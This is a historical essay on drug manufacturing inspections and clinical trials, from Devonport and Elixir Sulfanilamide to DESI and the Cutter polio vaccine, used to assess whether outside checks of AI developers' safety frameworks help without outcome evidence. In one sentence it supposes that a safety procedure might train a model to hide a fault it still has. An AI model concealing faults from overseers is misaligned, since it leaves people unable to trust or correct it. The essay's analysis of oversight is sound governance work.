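# Drug factory inspections, clinical trials and the checking of AI safety procedures

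## What a factory inspection checks and what a clinical trial shows

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding rules on how companies make, test and keep records of medicines. Regulators enforce these rules by inspecting factories. A clinical trial tests a medicine on people to measure whether it helps them. Drug regulators generally want both GMP compliance and trial evidence before a new medicine goes on sale, because a drug made without any faults may still not work, and manufacturing errors can ruin an effective drug.

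Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow the factory inspection half of this arrangement. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish safety frameworks, which are documents saying how they will test for severe risks and limit them. Under these proposals, outsiders would verify that a developer did what its framework, or the law, prescribes. That is a conformity check, like a GMP inspection. There is still little outcome evidence, meaning evidence that following the procedures makes a model safe. Can checking that a developer followed its safety procedures serve the same purpose as a factory inspection without an equivalent of the clinical trial? Drug regulation offers decades of cases to learn from, some of them fatal, but understanding them requires a fairly exact idea of what inspectors and trial investigators each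 do.

### Inside the factory

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the core GMP rules for finished drugs, which are in Parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules rely on paperwork. *Documentation and Records* (Patel and Chotai, 2011) starts from the industry maxim that anything not written down did not happen, and it lists the documents a plant needs. A standard operating procedure gives step-by-step instructions for a task such as cleaning a mixer. A batch record contains the instructions for making one batch, with blanks for operators to fill in as they work. Test methods describe how laboratory staff should measure a sample, and a specification sets the limits the sample has to meet.

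When a company makes a batch of tablets, an operator weighs out the active ingredient, enters the weight in the batch record and signs; a second person checks the step and signs too. Laboratory staff test samples of the finished tablets against the specification for properties such as identity and strength. The company's quality unit then reads the whole record, looks into anything unusual, and releases or rejects the batch. Anyone who corrects an entry has to sign and date the correction and leave the original legible, and the company keeps the file for at least a year after the batch expires.

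Release tests alone would not be enough to check a batch, since many destroy the sample and the laboratory tests only a few units out of thousands. US law therefore treats a drug as "adulterated" if the company broke good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules in making it, even when every sample passed.

FDA investigators usually arrive unannounced for routine inspections of American plants. *Production and Process Controls* (Shah and Pawar, 2015), a training talk by two FDA officials, divides what they inspect into six areas: quality, production, laboratory, materials, facilities and equipment, and packaging and labelling. Investigators compare batch records with the written instructions, watch operators at work, ask what happened after failed tests and complaints, and look at the equipment. Looking at the equipment can reveal problems that a company's reports miss. According to Citeline's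 *Baxter's Drug Sterilization Procedures*, FDA inspectors at the infusion maker Baxter found broken insulation on an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser) on a day when the company reported that the insulation was adequate, and saw leaks on a day when it reported none. They also found that a pump alarm did not sound when the pump failed, and that the plant's own inspection procedures did not cover the alarm.

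Most inspection findings are more routine. AIChE, the chemical engineers' professional body, ranks missing written procedures fourth among violations of the American rules, poor cleaning and maintenance fifth, and problems with procedures for sterile drugs twelfth.

At the end of the visit the investigator gives the company a list of objectionable conditions, known as Form 483, and the company replies with its explanations and planned corrections. If the faults are serious or the reply is weak, the FDA can send a public warning letter, hold up approval of new drugs from that site, or stop the plant's products at the border. It can also ask a court to seize stock or shut down production. In the European Union, national inspectorates inspect plants under very similar rules, and a company that fails an inspection can lose its manufacturing licence. A legally accountable "qualified person" must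 also certify each batch before release.

### Inside the trial

Clinical trials test whether a drug helps patients, which a factory inspection does not check. Companies usually run trials in phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and investigators look for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with something else in several hundred to several thousand patients, and approval rests mainly on these comparisons. Phase 4 studies take place after the drug is on the market.

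The comparison carries the weight. Patients get better and worse for all sorts of reasons, so a trial needs a control group, whose members receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Randomisation means that chance decides who goes into which group. A doctor can't steer the healthier patients towards the new drug, and differences that nobody thought to measure tend to even out as the groups grow. Where possible neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. The investigators also name an endpoint in advance, which is the outcome they will count: deaths, say, or strokes. (Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory value that takes the place of the outcome patients care about.)

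Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 70 die in the drug group against 100 in the placebo group. If the drug did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in between one and two of every hundred such trials. The result is therefore decent evidence of efficacy, which is the benefit a drug produces under trial conditions. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, where patients may be older and forget doses.

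Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA long interpreted this as requiring at least two convincing trials. A 1997 law confirmed that the agency may accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence.

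Trials also reveal harm. FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.* describes the case of phenformin, a diabetes drug approved in 1959. A large randomised, placebo-controlled trial began testing it in the 1960s, and in 1971 the investigators dropped it after seeing signs of a link to cardiovascular deaths. In 1977 the US government forced it off the market because of another danger, lactic acidosis, a rare reaction that killed about half the patients who had it. Tablets made exactly to specification carried these risks, so even the best factory inspections would not have detected them.

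### Three claims behind the word "validated"

People in the industry, and increasingly people who write about AI assurance, call a process or product "validated" when they may mean any of three things:

- This batch conforms to the procedure. Batch records, release tests and inspections bear on this.
- The procedure reliably yields a product that meets its specification. Documented proof of this is process validation.
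- A product that meets the specification helps patients. Only outcome evidence, usually from trials, can settle it.

*The Medical Device Validation Handbook*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, says the official definitions of validation lack specificity. The American device rule it quotes did distinguish process validation from design validation. Process validation concerned whether a process turns out products "meeting its predetermined specifications", while design validation concerned whether those specifications "conform with user needs and intended use(s)". For drugs, FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) has companies collect data from process design through commercial production to establish that the process can consistently deliver a quality product. These data don't show that the drug works, since a company could collect the same data for a sugar pill.

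Regulators did not always ask for process validation. *Current GMP standards for the production of vaccines and antibodies* (Covarrubias, Rivera and colleagues, 2022) points out that the first British GMP guide, published in 1971, did not mention it. A disaster in 1972 showed why it was needed.

### Devonport, 1972

Between 29 February and 2 March 1972, five patients died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, after infusions of dextrose, a sugar solution. According to the health secretary's statements in Hansard (1972), the record of Parliament, the bottles all came from one sub-batch of about 600 that Evans Medical had made at Speke, in Liverpool, and issued in April 1971. The company was reputable, as several members of Parliament said.

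Only the top two shelves of the autoclave got hot enough to sterilise the bottles, according to the Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport incident 50 years on*. The firm's staff tested bottles only from the top shelf, found nothing wrong and released the whole load. The fault came from a change in how the operators ran the machine, which Patel and Chotai say the operators passed on by word of mouth and never wrote down. Maintenance was poor, and operators regularly departed from the written instructions, often to make up for faulty equipment.

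Bacteria then had eleven months to grow. Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, repeated the process in the laboratory and found that some species reached about ten million organisms per millilitre within three weeks at room temperature. They attributed at least four of the deaths to acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to toxins from the bacteria. The official inquiry, led by the barrister C. M. Clothier, blamed "human failings" at the company. It added that too many people thought sterilising fluids was easy work for unskilled men with simple plant, "a view of the task which is wrong in every respect" (quoted in Hansard, 12 July 1972).

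The batch did not conform to the procedure, and a good inspector might have caught that, but regulators also took away a lesson about validation. Better sampling in the release test would very probably have saved those patients. Hansard for 9 March 1972 records that a laboratory had looked at 155 bottles from the sub-batch and found two-thirds of them clear. If a third of a load is contaminated, twelve bottles drawn at random from every part of it will all be clean less than 1% of the time, whereas twelve from the top shelf will be clean every time. Rycroft and Moon (1975), in *An 'in-production' method for testing the sterility of infusion fluids*, accordingly rotated their test bottles through all regions of the steriliser from batch to batch.

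But they also warned that any such test has a large sampling error. If one bottle in a hundred is contaminated, twelve random bottles will all be clean 89% of the time. No affordable number of test bottles can show that contamination is as rare as one in a million, the usual standard today for products sterilised in their final container.

Evidence about the sterilisation process can show that a bottle is very likely to be sterile. Microbiologists measure a D-value, the time at a given temperature that kills 90% of a given organism. If a bottle starts with a million spores and the D-value is one minute, six minutes leave one spore on average, and twelve minutes leave a one-in-a-million chance that any survives. The calculation holds only if every bottle gets its twelve minutes at that temperature, including the one at the back of the lowest shelf. To validate a steriliser, engineers put temperature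 probes and heat-resistant spores throughout a load, run the cycle repeatedly, find the coldest spot and set the time with a safety margin. They also find out which settings matter. An operator at Speke who intervened to keep the machine's cycle moving had no such findings to consult, and an inspector would not have known which departures from the procedure were trivial and which were lethal.

The US pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, already held in 1970 that a passed sterility test inspires confidence only if the lot has been through "a sterilization procedure of proven effectiveness", a passage reprinted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *USP <1211>* (2009). A run of contaminated infusions on both sides of the Atlantic turned this principle into a demand. *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products* reports an estimated 2,000 to 8,000 bloodstream infections in the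 American outbreak of 1970 and 1971, with about one patient in ten dying during the infection or soon after. The infections came from Abbott Laboratories bottles whose screw caps had a new liner, and the liner picked up bacteria while the bottles cooled after sterilisation. Those bottles would have passed a check that workers had fitted the specified cap. After inspecting several manufacturers, the FDA proposed special rules for infusions in 1976. It never made them final, though Pharmaceutical Technology (2018) credits them with establishing formal requirements to validate critical steps such as sterilisation.

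It is harder to say how much the inspections themselves contribute. *Quality Culture* (2019), a post by the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes from Clothier the warning that rules and inspections alone could not guarantee against another Devonport. A reader, John Turner, objected in a comment that inspections have "greatly reduced" the likelihood of such incidents. He recalled that the UK inspectorate had barely started in 1972 and grew from about eight inspectors to sixteen by 1974. His claim that inspections reduced the risk seems likely to be true, but neither he nor the MHRA gives a figure for the reduction.

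### What a check is worth

From these three claims, a regulator can infer that a batch of a drug should work. The trial showed that product made by process P works, and the inspection shows that this batch came from P. Process validation gives grounds for thinking that P makes much the same product each time, and therefore that the tablets in the pharmacy resemble those in the trial.

Take away the trial and the inspector's finding is still true, but all that follows from it is that the batch came from P. Whether anyone should care depends on what P does. This is roughly where a conformity check on an AI developer stands if nobody has shown that its safety procedure works. It would be too quick to call such a check worthless, though, since people act sensibly on unproven procedures all the time. A simple formula, offered as this reference's own illustration, makes the trade-off visible:

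**Gain from checking = (rise in compliance) × (harm rate without the procedure − harm rate with it)**

In an invented example, 60% of developers follow a procedure when nobody checks and 95% do when somebody does, so checking raises compliance by 35 percentage points. When developers skip the procedure, 10% of their models cause some defined harm. The check's effect on harm then depends on what percentage of models cause that harm when developers follow the procedure.

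| Effect of the procedure | Harm rate with it | Overall harm at 60% compliance | Overall harm at 95% compliance | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts harm | 2% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 2.8 points |
| Changes nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Raises harm | 12% | 11.2% | 11.9% | −0.7 points |

The case in the last row can happen because a safety procedure can do damage, for instance by taking staff away from more useful work or by training a model to hide a fault it still has. Enforcing such a procedure more strictly spreads the damage.

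If the three cases are equally likely, the expected gain from checking is 0.7 points, a quarter of the gain when the procedure is known to work. It is positive only because the assumed benefit in the good case is much larger than the assumed harm in the bad case. If only the 2% and 12% cases are possible, checking has a positive expected gain when the chance that the procedure helps is above one in five. On these numbers, someone who thinks AI safety procedures are probably useless but occasionally very good should still want them checked. If nearly every developer would comply without checks, checking gains almost nothing, however good the procedure is.

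All of this assumes that checking has no effect except to raise compliance. It assumes that checking costs nothing, produces no information, doesn't give the public false confidence in a model, and doesn't lock developers into a procedure they would otherwise have improved. Devonport is a reason to doubt that checking produces no information. Doctors there noticed that the dead patients had all received dextrose from the same sub-batch, and within days hospitals across the country were taking those bottles off their shelves. They could identify the bottles because Evans Medical had numbered them.

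## American medicines before and after proof of efficacy was required

From 1906 to 1962, American law required medicines to be properly made but did not require proof that they worked. Federal officials checked their purity, strength and labelling. Some of this work was clearly useful, so conformity checks can have value even without evidence of outcomes.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that the Act required only that drugs meet standards of strength and purity, and that companies did not have to submit anything to the government before selling a product. In 1910 officials seized a large stock of Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer, which was worthless, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about effectiveness.

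Congress responded in 1912 by forbidding false therapeutic claims, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh, sold an extract of horsetail weed called Banbar as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar, but the jury found for Barlett.

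### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

By 1937 doctors had been using sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The control laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and found it satisfactory, and the company sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). More than 100 people died of kidney failure, many of them children with sore throats. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons distributed, and the unrecovered gallons caused all the deaths.

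Massengill had made the elixir as intended. The firm's owner said "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that analysts found exactly the ingredients the company had named. The FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the bottles held none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. An inspector who checked every weighing and signature at the plant could have passed the lot. The company had not tested the elixir for toxicity. As Ballentine notes, a few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

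Congress had argued over a new drug law for years before the deaths led it to act. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not act within a set time, approval was automatic. The Act authorised factory inspections. It also required that the methods, facilities and controls for making a new drug be "adequate", as Junod recounts in *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (2004).

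Companies still did not have to show that a drug worked. In December 1939 the FDA did warn manufacturers that it would treat some ovary extracts as adulterated and misbranded, because they contained nothing with any hormonal activity. A year later it retreated, taking the position that the 1938 Act did not prevent physicians from using harmless, inert products if the label was honest. From 1941, according to the FDA, such an extract was supposed to carry the statement that it "does not contain any known therapeutically useful constituent" of the gland it came from, so a manufacturer could follow the rule and still sell a product that did patients no good.

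### Winthrop's sulfathiazole tablets

Doctors gave sulfathiazole, a newer relative of sulfanilamide, for pneumonia and for staphylococcal infections of the blood. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York shipped about 400,000 sulfathiazole tablets contaminated with phenobarbital, a powerful sedative. Time reported that several days later a doctor complained that the pills had made a patient dangerously drowsy, and the company's chemists discovered the contamination. The batch was easy to recognise because Winthrop had marked it MP029.

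The FDA first heard of the contamination from Farmington, Missouri, not from Winthrop. By 29 March 1941 hundreds of federal inspectors were hunting for the tablets. Two days later the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, said that the company's failure to notify the agency immediately had "as yet not been satisfactorily explained". US Deadly Events' *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning (tablets contaminated with phenobarbital)*, a compilation of press reports and later books, traces the search. On 2 April the American Medical Association reported that 280,000 of about 386,000 tablets had been recovered. The rest, more than 100,000, had been swallowed or were still missing over three months after the company shipped them.

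Because of the error, tablets from one lot contained an average of 350 milligrams of phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole, according to a textbook quoted in US Deadly Events. A dose of 100 to 150 milligrams of phenobarbital is enough to bring on sleep, so a patient who took two tablets at a time would have swallowed about five to seven times that amount. A patient with pneumonia would also have gone without treatment.

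Estimates of the deaths vary widely. On 31 March Campbell knew of five deaths and about a hundred cases of other ill effects, and could not say for certain that the drug alone had killed anyone. A week later the American Medical Association's journal listed seventeen deaths that "may have been attributable" to the tablets. A 2006 book on disasters gives at least 82. Junod reports more than 300 people killed or injured. The textbook gives 300 as the number of deaths alone, which US Deadly Events rejects as a probable misreading. Some of the uncertainty must come from the patients' condition, since pneumonia killed many people in 1941 who had taken no phenobarbital.

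*The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) reports that FDA investigators examined the plant and Winthrop's attempt to recall the tablets, and found "numerous control deficiencies" in production and serious irregularities in the recall. The disaster book traces the contamination to an error during tabletting, when a machine presses powder into pills. If the textbook's figures are right, even a crude laboratory test would have stopped the batch, because almost any tablet from a lot with no sulfathiazole in it would fail an identity test. At Devonport, by contrast, a small sample could miss the contaminated bottles because they sat among clean ones.

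Winthrop pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding and was fined $15,800, according to the notice of judgment in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*. Time's *Impure Drugs* describes the firm as "in trouble again" over 73,000 ampoules of dextrose solution and some 22,000 packages of badly distilled water, which the FDA said contained mould, undissolved particles and substances that cause fever.

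The disaster had a more lasting effect on other manufacturers. The FDA required detailed controls on sulfathiazole production, first at Winthrop and then across the industry, and Swann says this approach became the basis for production standards for all medicines. The 1938 Act already required "adequate" controls, so Winthrop was legally obliged to have them when it made the tablets. But it was only after the disaster that the FDA added questions to the drug application to help manufacturers work out whether their controls were adequate.

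### Controls that needed no efficacy trial

Nobody needed a trial to show that keeping phenobarbital out of sulfathiazole tablets would save lives, and none was run. Doctors had been prescribing phenobarbital since 1912 and knew that a large dose could kill. The harm plainly came from a sedative getting into a product that should not have contained it. Keeping the two powders apart, checking the label on each drum and testing the finished tablets for identity all act directly on that cause. The formula for the gain from checking uses the harm rates with and without these precautions, and someone could have estimated both from ordinary pharmacology.

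Even if sulfathiazole had been as inert as the ovary extracts, controls that kept phenobarbital out of the tablets would still have prevented the poisonings. A conformity check on a medicine can keep out substances that should not be in the tablet and ensure that patients receive the intended drug. Keeping out harmful substances protects patients whether or not the drug works, but ensuring that they receive the drug is useful only if it does them some good.

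Conformity checks can therefore be useful before outcome evidence exists, but the elixir shows the limits of this. Massengill had a control laboratory, but it checked flavour and fragrance because nobody at the firm had recognised diethylene glycol as a hazard. Speke was an intermediate case, because everyone there knew that heat kills bacteria but the operators didn't know which changes to the steriliser's cycle were dangerous. People can rely on a control without a trial if they understand the hazard and how it arises, and can see that the control interrupts it, but otherwise somebody has to collect evidence that it works.

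A modern trial would also have added little to the case for checking insulin and penicillin. From 1941 the law required the FDA to test every batch of insulin for purity, strength, quality and identity before the maker could sell it, and Congress extended the system to penicillin in 1945. Neither drug had been through the kind of trial the FDA would later demand, but their effects were too large to miss. Before insulin, many diabetics had no treatment except a diet close to starvation, so a weak batch could do obvious damage. The FDA says the insulin programme raised the quality of the industry's product so much that batch testing was no longer necessary by the 1990s.

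Most of the evidence on what the wider manufacturing controls achieved is testimony. Richard Williams, an FDA inspector who left for the drug company Richardson-Merrell in 1962 and helped to introduce good manufacturing practice (GMP) there, had no doubt that the rules had made drugs more reliable. Arthur Beebe, who spent forty years at the agency, thought that "the big drug problems came much later on after GMP's were promulgated". Junod quotes both from oral history interviews. Beebe's remark could mean that manufacturing got worse, or that inspectors with clearer rules found faults that earlier inspectors had missed. Neither recollection includes a count of contaminated batches before and after the rules took effect.

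### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Well-known pharmacologists told the senators how the typical drug study differed from a well-controlled one, and in 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that covered efficacy, manufacturing controls and drug patents. The bill passed because of thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on the market in much of the world. The William S. Merrell Company had submitted an application to the FDA to sell the drug, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve it because the safety data were insufficient. By late 1961 thalidomide was known to cause severe malformations in babies. According to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, Merrell had meanwhile handed out more than two million tablets in the United States for "investigational use", which the law left mostly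 unregulated.

President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to supply substantial evidence that a drug worked, and the FDA had to actively approve each application rather than let it take effect when a deadline passed. The law also required informed consent from people in drug studies and made GMP a statutory requirement. Thalidomide had frightened the public into supporting the bill, but its two most lasting provisions, proof of efficacy and statutory GMP, would not have dealt with thalidomide's particular danger, because the drug was properly made and worked as a sleeping pill.

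Before 1962, FDA inspectors mainly checked companies against the companies' own paperwork. Junod writes that by the 1950s their job was to see that manufacturers were using the controls described in their approved applications. Outsiders checking an AI developer against its own safety framework would have much the same job. The 1962 law gave inspectors common rules to apply to every manufacturer, and the first good manufacturing practice (GMP) regulations followed in 1963.

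So many companies had trouble complying that the FDA started an Intensified Drug Inspection Program. The idea came from an argument between Al Barnard, an FDA official, and a colleague who said the only way to regulate the industry was to certify all drugs batch by batch, as the agency did with antibiotics. Barnard replied that certification did no more than any other system to ensure a perfect drug supply. He said the agency needed inspectors who stayed at a plant long enough to learn how it ran and whether its process "could be consistently repeated". Some of these inspections lasted nearly a year. One former official said their mission was to inspect companies into compliance or put them out of business.

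The programme had drawbacks that the simple formula for the gain from checking leaves out. Gerald Vince, who coordinated it, thought it was right, given how marginal some of the firms were, but also "a bit overdone". Inspectors spent too long hunting for small deviations at firms that were already acceptable. Beebe complained of inspectors "who think they're God" and who saw everything as black or white. Williams, by then in industry, found that some inspectors could not answer questions about the rules they were enforcing. Williams still wanted strict enforcement, because Richardson-Merrell was paying to comply and hoped its competitors would have to pay too.

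### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 law also covered drugs already on the market. Thousands had been introduced since 1938 with evidence of safety alone, and the FDA now had to decide which of them worked. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its operating arm, the National Research Council, to make the first assessment. The National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969) shows that the Council divided the work among panels of specialists in fields such as heart drugs, anaesthesia, skin disease and dentistry. The panels judged published studies and any other evidence the manufacturers supplied, but ran no new trials.

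They graded each claim on a drug's label separately, which meant more than 16,000 claims for over 3,000 products, or about five apiece. There were six grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | Substantial evidence supported the claim |
| Effective, but | The drug worked, with a reservation, for instance that a safer one existed |
| Probably effective | The claim was likely to be true but needed more evidence |
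| Possibly effective | There was little evidence for the claim |
| Ineffective | There was no acceptable evidence for the claim |
| Ineffective as a fixed combination | A mixture of drugs did no more than one of its ingredients alone |

The panels' grades were advisory. The FDA reviewed them, published its own initial findings and let manufacturers submit better evidence or ask for a hearing. It then put each drug into one of two final classes. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* defines "effective" as effective for at least one use on the label, so a drug could be classed as effective after losing most of its claims. The other class was for drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, and a company that kept selling one faced enforcement action. Some of these drugs may still have had benefits that nobody had studied properly.

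The FDA says that by 1984 it had completed final action on 3,443 products, of which 2,225 were effective, 1,051 were not effective and 167 were pending. That total includes the pending products, which had not had final action, so the agency had decided only 3,276 cases. Just under a third of those products were not effective.

The FDA issued final decisions on some products only in 2020 and on others in March and April 2022, sixty years after Congress passed the law. Its list of open proceedings still includes Donnatal, which combines a barbiturate with drugs that calm spasms of the gut, and an extended-release form of nitroglycerin. Companies may keep selling a drug while its case is open. Removing an established product under a new efficacy requirement can therefore take decades.

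The two-thirds pass rate for old American drugs is a poor guide to how often other unproven procedures turn out to work. Doctors had already had years to abandon the products that disappointed them, and a drug needed only one successful claim to count as passing. Best-selling and obscure medicines also count equally in the totals.

These results also do not show how well the companies had made the drugs, because the panels read studies and did not visit factories. All the products they reviewed had come to market under the 1938 requirement for adequate controls, but enforcement was uneven. A company could have made any of the 1,051 failures flawlessly, and poor manufacturing could have made particular batches of any of the 2,225 successes useless.

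Upjohn's Panalba capsule combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. Because it was an antibiotic, the FDA checked it very strictly, certifying it batch by batch. Years of these tests showed that the capsules contained both drugs, but not that the second was worth taking. The experts judged Panalba ineffective as a fixed combination, and patients ran the risks of two drugs to get the benefit of one. In 1968 the FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, moved to revoke its certification, calling it "irrational therapy" to give a patient two ingredients when one could cure the patient. Upjohn fought the decision in court and lost.

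Unlike Panalba, digitalis was an effective drug that was often poorly made. Doctors had used this heart drug, which comes from the foxglove, since the eighteenth century, and it remained central to cardiac care. The gap between a helpful dose and a dangerous one is narrow, so the strength of each tablet matters. Yet the FDA had to seize products whose strength was far from what the label stated, and in the 1970s it launched a voluntary certification programme to deal with "rampant poor quality". Patients taking digitalis needed better manufacturing control, but it could do nothing more for patients taking Panalba.

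### Homeopathic drugs and dietary supplements

Some products sold in America are still regulated roughly as all medicines were before 1962. Companies must follow rules on how they make these products, but do not have to prove that they work before selling them. Homeopathic drugs are one example. They are usually extreme dilutions of substances that, in larger amounts, cause symptoms like the patient's. The 1938 Act recognises the homeopaths' own book of standards, so these products are legally drugs and their makers have to follow GMP.

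The FDA has never approved a homeopathic product as safe and effective. It left these products out of the review of non-prescription medicines that it began in 1972, and for decades it mostly tolerated them. Legally, they are unapproved new drugs, and the agency could act against them at any time. Under guidance it issued in December 2022, it gives priority to acting against those that pose the most risk, such as injections, products for children and products with serious quality problems.

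Hyland's Teething Tablets were a product of this sort. They contained belladonna, a poisonous plant, in what was meant to be a tiny and harmless amount. In 2010 the FDA's laboratory found that the amount varied from tablet to tablet, and its inspectors found poor manufacturing controls at the factory. The agency had also received reports of children with symptoms that fitted belladonna poisoning. The company recalled the tablets and later sold a reformulated version. In January 2017 the FDA announced that it had again found inconsistent amounts of belladonna in homeopathic teething tablets, sometimes far above the amount on the label.

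This conformity check was useful even though the medicine had no proven benefit. As with Winthrop's tablets, the harm was already understood, because the effects of belladonna on children were well known. But better control of sulfathiazole kept a valuable treatment on the market, while perfect control of the teething tablets could at most have made them harmless, and parents could have had the same safety by not buying them. When a product has no benefit, checking it has to be weighed against the cheaper option of doing without it.

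A 1994 law treats dietary supplements as a kind of food, and sellers do not need FDA approval. They may say, for example, that a supplement supports memory, but the label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, and they may not claim that the supplement treats or prevents a disease. In 2007 the agency issued GMP rules for supplements too, which require companies to control the identity, purity, strength and composition of what they sell.

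A supplement can meet manufacturing standards and still fail in a trial. The Ginkgo Evaluation of Memory study, which reported in 2008, tested an extract of ginkgo leaf that the manufacturer had standardised so that each dose was alike. Investigators gave it or a placebo to 3,069 volunteers aged 75 or over and followed them for about six years. Dementia developed in 277 of the 1,545 people who took ginkgo (18%) and 246 of the 1,524 who took the placebo (16%), a difference well within the range of chance. Because the extract was consistent, weak batches were unlikely to explain the negative result.

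Some supplement bottles carry a quality seal from a private body. The best known comes from USP, the publisher of the US pharmacopoeia. Its seal means that the bottle contains the listed ingredients in the stated amounts, that contaminants are below set limits, and that the company followed GMP. A company can earn the seal without showing that the supplement benefits the people who take it.

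## The 1955 Cutter polio vaccine: a successful trial followed by faulty batches

Ginkgo extract met its manufacturing standard and then failed in a trial. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, did very well in a huge trial in 1954, but a year later some of the first commercial batches gave children polio. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California, had made those batches, and they had passed the safety tests the American government required.

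### The 1954 field trial

Most people who catch the polio virus never notice it, but in a small minority it attacks the nerves and causes paralysis or death. Salk made his vaccine by treating the virus with formaldehyde, which should leave it unable to infect anyone but still able to provoke antibodies. According to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI), he tested the vaccine on monkeys and then, from 1952, in small trials near Pittsburgh, where recipients produced antibodies. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, organised a trial among schoolchildren to find out whether the vaccine also prevented paralysis.

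In some districts, the trial randomly assigned children to three injections of either vaccine or placebo, and neither the families nor the doctors who diagnosed polio knew which a child had received. Other districts offered the vaccine to second-graders and compared them with first- and third-graders, who got no injections. That comparison is less reliable because families who accepted the vaccine may have differed from the rest, and doctors could know who had received it.

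Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan led the analysis, published as the Poliomyelitis Vaccine Evaluation Center's *Evaluation of 1954 Field Trials of Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). In the placebo districts, 33 of about 201,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio, compared with 115 of about 201,000 who got the placebo, a reduction of 71%. In the other districts, the rates of paralytic polio per 100,000 were 17 among vaccinated children and 46 among children in the comparison grades.

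More than 420,000 children received the trial vaccine, and the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) mentions no excess of paralysis among them in the four weeks after an injection. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine the following spring, so if the trial vaccine had been as contaminated, the investigators would very probably have noticed.

But all the vaccine in the trial came from two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter, Wyeth and Pitman-Moore had also made lots that passed the tests, but the Foundation left those lots out to keep the product uniform. Even the trial vaccine had been hard to make. Two of the first six lots failed the Public Health Service's tests for live virus, and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. The Foundation's advisers delayed the trial for four weeks, until they had seen negative results from ten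 more batches and from about 7,500 Pittsburgh children Salk had injected with commercially produced vaccine.

### Six licences in one day

Francis announced the results on 12 April 1955. The same day, a group of consultants unanimously recommended licensing the vaccine, the Public Health Service issued official "minimum requirements" for making it, and the government licensed Sharp & Dohme and the five companies above. Officials could move this fast because the companies had been sending in records and samples since January. Officials released thirteen lots within two days, four of them Cutter's, and forty by 27 April.

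The commercial vaccine went through much less outside testing than the trial vaccine, as the Public Health Service's account makes clear:

| | Trial vaccine, 1954 | Commercial vaccine, April 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Two | Six licensed |
| Tests for live virus | The maker, Salk's laboratory and the government laboratory each tested every lot | The maker tested every lot; the government laboratory ran cell tests on about half and finished monkey tests on six |
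| Basis for release | Results from all three laboratories and approval by the Foundation's committee | For most lots, a review of the maker's written record |

That review was a conformity check, in which officials compared a company's record of each lot with the requirements, as they did for most vaccines and similar products. Companies sent records only for the lots they wanted to sell. A company that had thrown away a third of its lots because they contained live virus could therefore have sent the same paperwork as one that had never lost any.

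The vaccine had also changed slightly since the trial. The trial version contained merthiolate, a preservative that turned out to weaken the vaccine, and manufacturers had to discard several million doses. The Public Health Service considered vaccine without merthiolate a technically different product and asked for more data before licensing it.

### How formaldehyde inactivates the virus

The news agency UPI (1955) outlined how technicians made the vaccine. They grew each of the three types of poliovirus on minced monkey kidney, then spun and filtered the fluid to remove kidney cells and bacteria. They added formaldehyde and kept the mixture at body temperature. If tests then showed no live virus, they combined the three types.

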